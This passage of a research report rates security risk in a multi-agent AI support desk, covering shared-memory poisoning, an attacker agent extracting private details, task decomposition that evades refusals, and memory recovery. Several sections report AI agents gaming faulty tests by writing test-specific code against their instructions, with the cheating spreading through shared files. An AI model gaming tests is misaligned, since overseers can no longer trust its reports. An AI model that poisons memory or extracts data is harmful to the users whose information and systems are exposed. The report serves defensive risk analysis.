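If firms fix their highest-rated risks first, this would also distort the results, because those risks would then cause fewer incidents and accurate ratings would look too high. Researchers could avoid this by having attackers who adapt target unprotected copies of each system, with the same budget for every attack. For the support desk, they could measure how often a false fix reached the live servers and how much harm it did there. They would still need records from real firms to learn how often anyone attempts these attacks.

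## Whether surfaces can be rated one at a time

Each tier or severity score for the support desk describes one surface or one flaw, but the desk's owners need to know the risk of the whole system. This requires *risk aggregation*, which NIST's glossary defines as combining several risks into one to understand the overall risk more completely. When parts of a system share state, the shortcut of giving the system the highest rating of any part can produce the wrong tier, even if every separate rating is correct.

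### Five agents and one store

Suppose each of the support desk's five agents has a 2% chance per month of writing a poisoned entry to the long-term memory, and every agent that reads the memory follows that entry. The firm calls a monthly likelihood of up to 5% Low, so each agent is a Low risk. If the chances are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents writes such an entry is 1 − 0.98^*n*, by the same formula used for repeated attempts.

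| Agents sharing the memory | Each agent's monthly exposure | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | Low |
| 2 | 4.0% | Low |
| 3 | 5.9% | Above Low |
| 5 | 9.6% | Above Low |
| 50 | 63.6% | Above Low |

The third agent takes the memory out of the Low band, although no agent has become easier to fool.

However, the agents may not be independent. If all five run the same model, wording that fools one may fool the others. In the extreme case, all five write a poisoned entry in a bad month and none does in any other month. The table compares this extreme case with the independent case, with and without a shared memory.

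| Memory | How agents fail | Chance that a given agent is affected | Chance that all five are affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | Independently | 2% | About 3 in a billion |
| Separate | Together | 2% | 2% |
| Shared | Independently | 9.6% | 9.6% |
| Shared | Together | 2% | 2% |

When the agents fail together, Low is still the correct likelihood, but an analyst who rated them separately would understate the impact. The analyst would report five risks, each with a Low likelihood of losing one agent, when the firm faces a single Low likelihood of losing all five at once.

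Real systems probably fall in between. The chance of at least one poisoned entry is between 2% and 10% whatever the correlation, and the separate ratings cannot narrow that range. If half of each agent's risk came from a cause shared by all five, the chance would be about 5.9%, just outside the Low band. Yang and colleagues list shared models, prompts and sources of evidence as common causes, none of which requires agents to collude.

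Running a different model in each agent would make the agents less likely to fail together. But it would also raise the chance of a poisoned entry from 2% towards 9.6%, because one fooled writer is enough. Different models help more when one agent has to approve another's entry. If each agent fails 2% of the time, both would fail 0.04% of the time when their failures are independent, and 2% of the time when they always fail together.

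The assumption that every reader obeys is also pessimistic. If agents obeyed one another's poisoned entries only a quarter of the time, each agent's exposure would be 3.9%, back in the Low band, and it would stay there until they obeyed about 39% of the time. An analyst therefore needs to know how often readers obey poisoned entries as well as how often writers fail.

### Removing the interaction

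Yang and colleagues distinguish four ways in which interaction between agents can contribute to harm. The examples below are invented.

| Relation | What happens without the interaction | Example at the support desk |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited | The harm stays about the same | An email persuades the intake agent to promise a refund |
| Amplified | The harm is still possible, but less likely, less lasting or less serious | A planted instruction misleads the intake agent's later runs, and through shared memory it misleads the other agents too |
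| Composition-induced | The harm disappears | A false "known fix" goes from an email to the live servers, although the intake agent cannot deploy code |
| Structurally multi-agent | The harm can no longer be defined | Two agents seem to confirm a fix independently, but both rely on the same planted entry |

An analyst can rate inherited harm one surface at a time. A rating for amplified harm also has to account for the other agents that the text reaches and their authority. With composition-induced harm, every separate rating can correctly be Low while the combination is dangerous. In the last example, the attacker damages the independence of two reports, which is not a property of either agent.

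To tell the first three apart, a researcher removes the interaction, keeps everything else the same, and compares the results. The firm could email its support desk 300 harmless false fixes, then repeat the test with a separate memory for each agent. If 12 reached the code in the first test and none in the second, the harm would probably be composition-induced. If 12 reached it in both, the shared memory would not be the cause, and the firm should look for another route, such as the task board.

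The test does not work for harms that require more than one agent, such as agreement that falsely appears independent, because a single agent cannot produce them. Researchers have to keep the team and change how the agents are related, for example by giving the two agents different sources. Even then, one change to a design often has several effects. Giving the agents separate memories would also deprive the coding agent of useful cases, so it might adopt fewer false fixes only because it was making fewer fixes overall.

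Few published evaluations make such comparisons. Yang and colleagues audited 44 works that evaluate the security of multi-agent systems. Of the 21 that studied inherited or amplified harm, only 6 compared the team with a single agent. The other 15 showed that attacks worked on a team, but not whether the same attacks would work as well on one agent. Of the 36 that studied effects with no single-agent counterpart, 12 varied the relation they were studying. Some works belong to both groups.

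The audit also found that thirteen works calculated their own attack success rate, but they did not all count the same event or use the same unit. An analyst therefore has to check whether a rate applies to a message, an agent or a whole run before using it.

Twenty works recorded everything the agents did during a run, but only one of them reported which events depended on which. The other 19 are of limited use for choosing which link to cut. Of the 44 works, 42 kept the same set of agents throughout, so they provide little evidence about systems that add agents as they work, where the number of possible writers grows.

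### How distance changes a leak

In *Topology Matters*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2025) varied the connections between agents while keeping the agents' tasks the same. They gave one agent an invented document containing private details such as names, dates and identification numbers. A second agent, the attacker, tried to obtain those details by presenting its questions as part of the team's work. The agents exchanged messages for up to ten rounds, and the researchers counted how many of the details appeared in the attacker's final message or could be inferred from it.

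The table shows the results for six agents in a chain, all running Llama-3.1-70B, with the private document at one end.

| Steps from the document to the attacker | Details recovered |
|---|---|
| 1 | 21.8% |
| 2 | 13.5% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 4 | 3.5% |
| 5 | 1.3% |

The agent with the document has the same instructions in every row, so a rating based on that agent alone would miss a seventeenfold difference in risk.

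The attacker recovered an average of 13.0% of the details across all positions in a chain and 25.3% when every agent could message every other. Most of that difference seems to come from distance, since neighbours in the chain leaked 25.0% on average, almost the same as agents in the fully connected team. The extra connections raised the average mainly by making every agent a neighbour. A store that all five support-desk agents can read and write has a similar effect, although Liu and colleagues tested messages, not stores.

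The models in this study are old, and the choice of model mattered a great deal. With six GPT-4o agents, leakage was between 2% and 5% in every layout, which is too low to rank the layouts reliably. Most leaks happened in the first few rounds, so a limit on conversation length would have to be very short to help.

Per-agent limits have the same weakness as per-agent ratings. Asif and Amiri showed that a chain of agents can leak more than any one agent's limit allows.

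### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

Agents can also pass on bad behaviour when nobody is attacking them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which agents solved programming problems. One test for each problem was wrong, so correct code always failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code aimed at particular tests and to report any problem they could not solve as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote such code anyway, for example code that returned the wrong answer the faulty test expected.

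When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, each agent could open a shared file containing its teammates' code from the previous round, with a label indicating whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid also planted records to isolate the effect of the cheat. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, adding one accepted cheat to the record raised cheating from 44% to 96%. With GPT-4.1, cheating rose from 9% to 86%. The 44% is far above the 7% for lone agents, probably mostly because the team agents were told that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. When Vaid told lone agents the same thing, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, only 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record did. The rise from 44% to 96% is therefore a better measure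 of what the shared record adds than the rise from 7% to 94%.

Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the rejected or accepted code also cheated. Other agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected solution in the file.

These results show how cheating spreads, but not how often an attacker would succeed. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but cheating also began without a planted cheat. For the support desk, the results suggest that testing each agent alone could be badly misleading. If five agents each had an independent 7% chance of cheating, the chance that at least one cheated would be about 30%. Once the system accepted that cheat, the other four agents' chance of cheating would no longer be 7%.

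Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating carried over only weakly through notes. Among new agents given only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat, 39% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% when the first agent had seen an empty record. The support desk's long-term memory holds summaries, so it may spread cheating less than the file workspace, where agents can read one another's drafts.

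### When interaction lowers the risk

Agents can correct one another, so a rating that rose with every extra agent would also be wrong. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated after seeing one teammate's unlabelled cheat. When an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 12 did, and after two warnings only 2 did. But in another experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the system had already accepted the cheat.

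In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful tasks to a single agent and to teams with different roles, connections and memories, mostly using GPT-4o. Most evaluations omit the single-agent comparison. The table shows how often the single agent and each team completed the harmful tasks.

| Design | Browser tasks | Coding tasks |
|---|---|---|
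| One agent | 10.0% | 9.4% |
| Coordinator with one helper that carries out its plan | 5.0% | 14.4% to 23.1% |
| Coordinator with four specialists | 31.0% | 17.5% |
| Four specialists in a chain | 16.0% | 42.5% |
| Four specialists that all communicate | 7.0% | 20.6% |

Most teams of agents were less safe than a single agent, but the safest design depended on the task. Hagag and colleagues suggest that a coordinator can divide a harmful browser task into steps that each look harmless to the specialist given that step. When all the specialists see the whole goal, each has a chance to recognise that it is harmful and refuse.

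Shared memory had mixed effects. On the 160 coding tasks, letting agents see one another's full history lowered the rate from 20.6% to 15.0% when all the specialists communicated, but raised it from 17.5% to 23.8% when they worked through a coordinator. These are differences of nine and ten tasks, so either could be partly chance. In a third set of 44 tasks, which involved controlling a desktop computer, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.2%, a difference of two tasks. The coordinator's effect on browser tasks and the chain's effect on coding tasks are much larger and more convincing.

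Stronger safety training can remove most of the difference between designs. GPT-5.4 completed no harmful coding tasks in any design and at most 3% of the browser tasks when the researchers varied its roles.

The attacker in this study was the user who gave the team its task, so more context could reveal the harmful intention. In a memory-poisoning attack, the extra context may include the attacker's text. At the support desk, sharing the original email might help the coding agent notice that a "known fix" was only a stranger's suggestion, but it would also expose the agent to any instructions in the email. The firm could not tell from the separate ratings for the email and the coding agent which effect was larger.

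### Why recovery belongs in the rating

A monthly likelihood measures how often poisoned entries arrive, but an entry in memory can keep doing harm until someone removes it. Suppose again that each of the five agents has a 2% chance of writing a poisoned entry each month. The table shows the chance that the memory contains at least one poisoned entry at a given time, once the system has been running long enough for that chance to level off.

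| Time before the firm removes an entry | Agents fail independently | Agents fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 9.6% | 2.0% |
| 3 months | 26.1% | 5.9% |
| 12 months | 70.2% | 21.5% |

Even in the case that began as Low, the chance rises above the Low band if removal takes three months. Two firms with identical agents and attackers could therefore need different ratings if one cleans its memory faster.

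Removing an entry can be difficult because many memory systems keep outdated entries as a record and mark them as revoked. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave five such systems an old policy and its replacement, then had agents act on whatever the memory returned. Two of the systems, one of them with a non-default setting, returned the revoked policy in every scenario and ranked it above the current one. The agents saw only the text, without the revocation mark, and took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials.

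Telling the agents to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37.2%, since nothing in the text showed which fact was superseded. A filter that withheld revoked entries from the agents reduced it to zero. But the filter works only if entries are marked as revoked. When the researchers supplied the policy change as ordinary text, three of the systems never recorded that the old policy had been revoked.

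The firm also has to find what agents derived from the entry. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) lists derived items such as summaries, search indexes, skills, permissions, stored plans and outputs that have left the system. It stresses that a recovery is complete only for the derived items that someone has found.

*MemTX* (2026) proposes recording these derivations as a graph. When someone retracts an entry, the system follows the graph to the items derived from it and handles each according to its type. It revokes beliefs, and it quarantines summaries and shared copies so that it can rebuild them from the remaining sources. It compensates for tool actions where possible and records the rest as irreversible. If an agent used an entry without recording that use, the repair will miss the result.

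For the false "known fix", a full recovery would involve at least the following work.

| Where | What to find | What to revoke | What to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-term memory | The false fix and later cases based on it | All of those entries | Case summaries, from the original emails |
| Task board and file workspace | Tasks and notes that repeat the fix | Open tasks and copied notes | Tasks for customers who still need help |
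| Saved run state | Runs that read the fix | Permission to resume them | The runs, from a point before they read it |
| Repository and live servers | The package and related code changes | The changes and any exposed credentials | The servers, from clean code |
| Outside the firm | Replies sent and data taken | Nothing | Customers' trust, as far as possible |

How much useful material the firm loses depends partly on how many messages agents combine in each summary, because combining fewer messages ties fewer harmless facts to a poisoned one. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a test on ten conversations in which researchers made a system forget 1% of the messages. This erased 73.0% of the memories derived from the conversations when the system had summarised whole sessions, but 3.8% when it had summarised four messages at a time.

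*memorywire* (2026), which proposes a common format for memory operations, measured recovery on a store with 30 poisoned entries. Its score is

recovery = harmonic mean of (poison removed, useful content kept) × resistance to the poison returning

Each part runs from 0 to 1, so doing nothing and deleting everything each score zero. A purge that removed all the poison but half the useful content would score 0.67 if none of the poison returned. Deleting every entry from untrusted sources scored highest of the seven procedures tested, at 0.64. Searching for suspicious content scored only 0.036, because the planted facts sounded plausible.

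As built, the support desk could not use the better procedure, because its memory does not record which customer supplied an entry. Recording the original sender would make recovery faster and more selective, but it would not make the first attack less likely to succeed.

Restoring an old snapshot of the whole system creates its own risks. Ding and colleagues explain that an agent may word its requests slightly differently after a restore, so outside services treat them as new and carry them out again. The agent could send a second payment or regain a revoked permission. Only 27 of the 435 works in their survey include a way to roll back, so an analyst will find little evidence on how long recovery takes or how often it fails. The firm can measure both by planting a harmless entry, letting the agents use it for a month, then trying to remove every trace.
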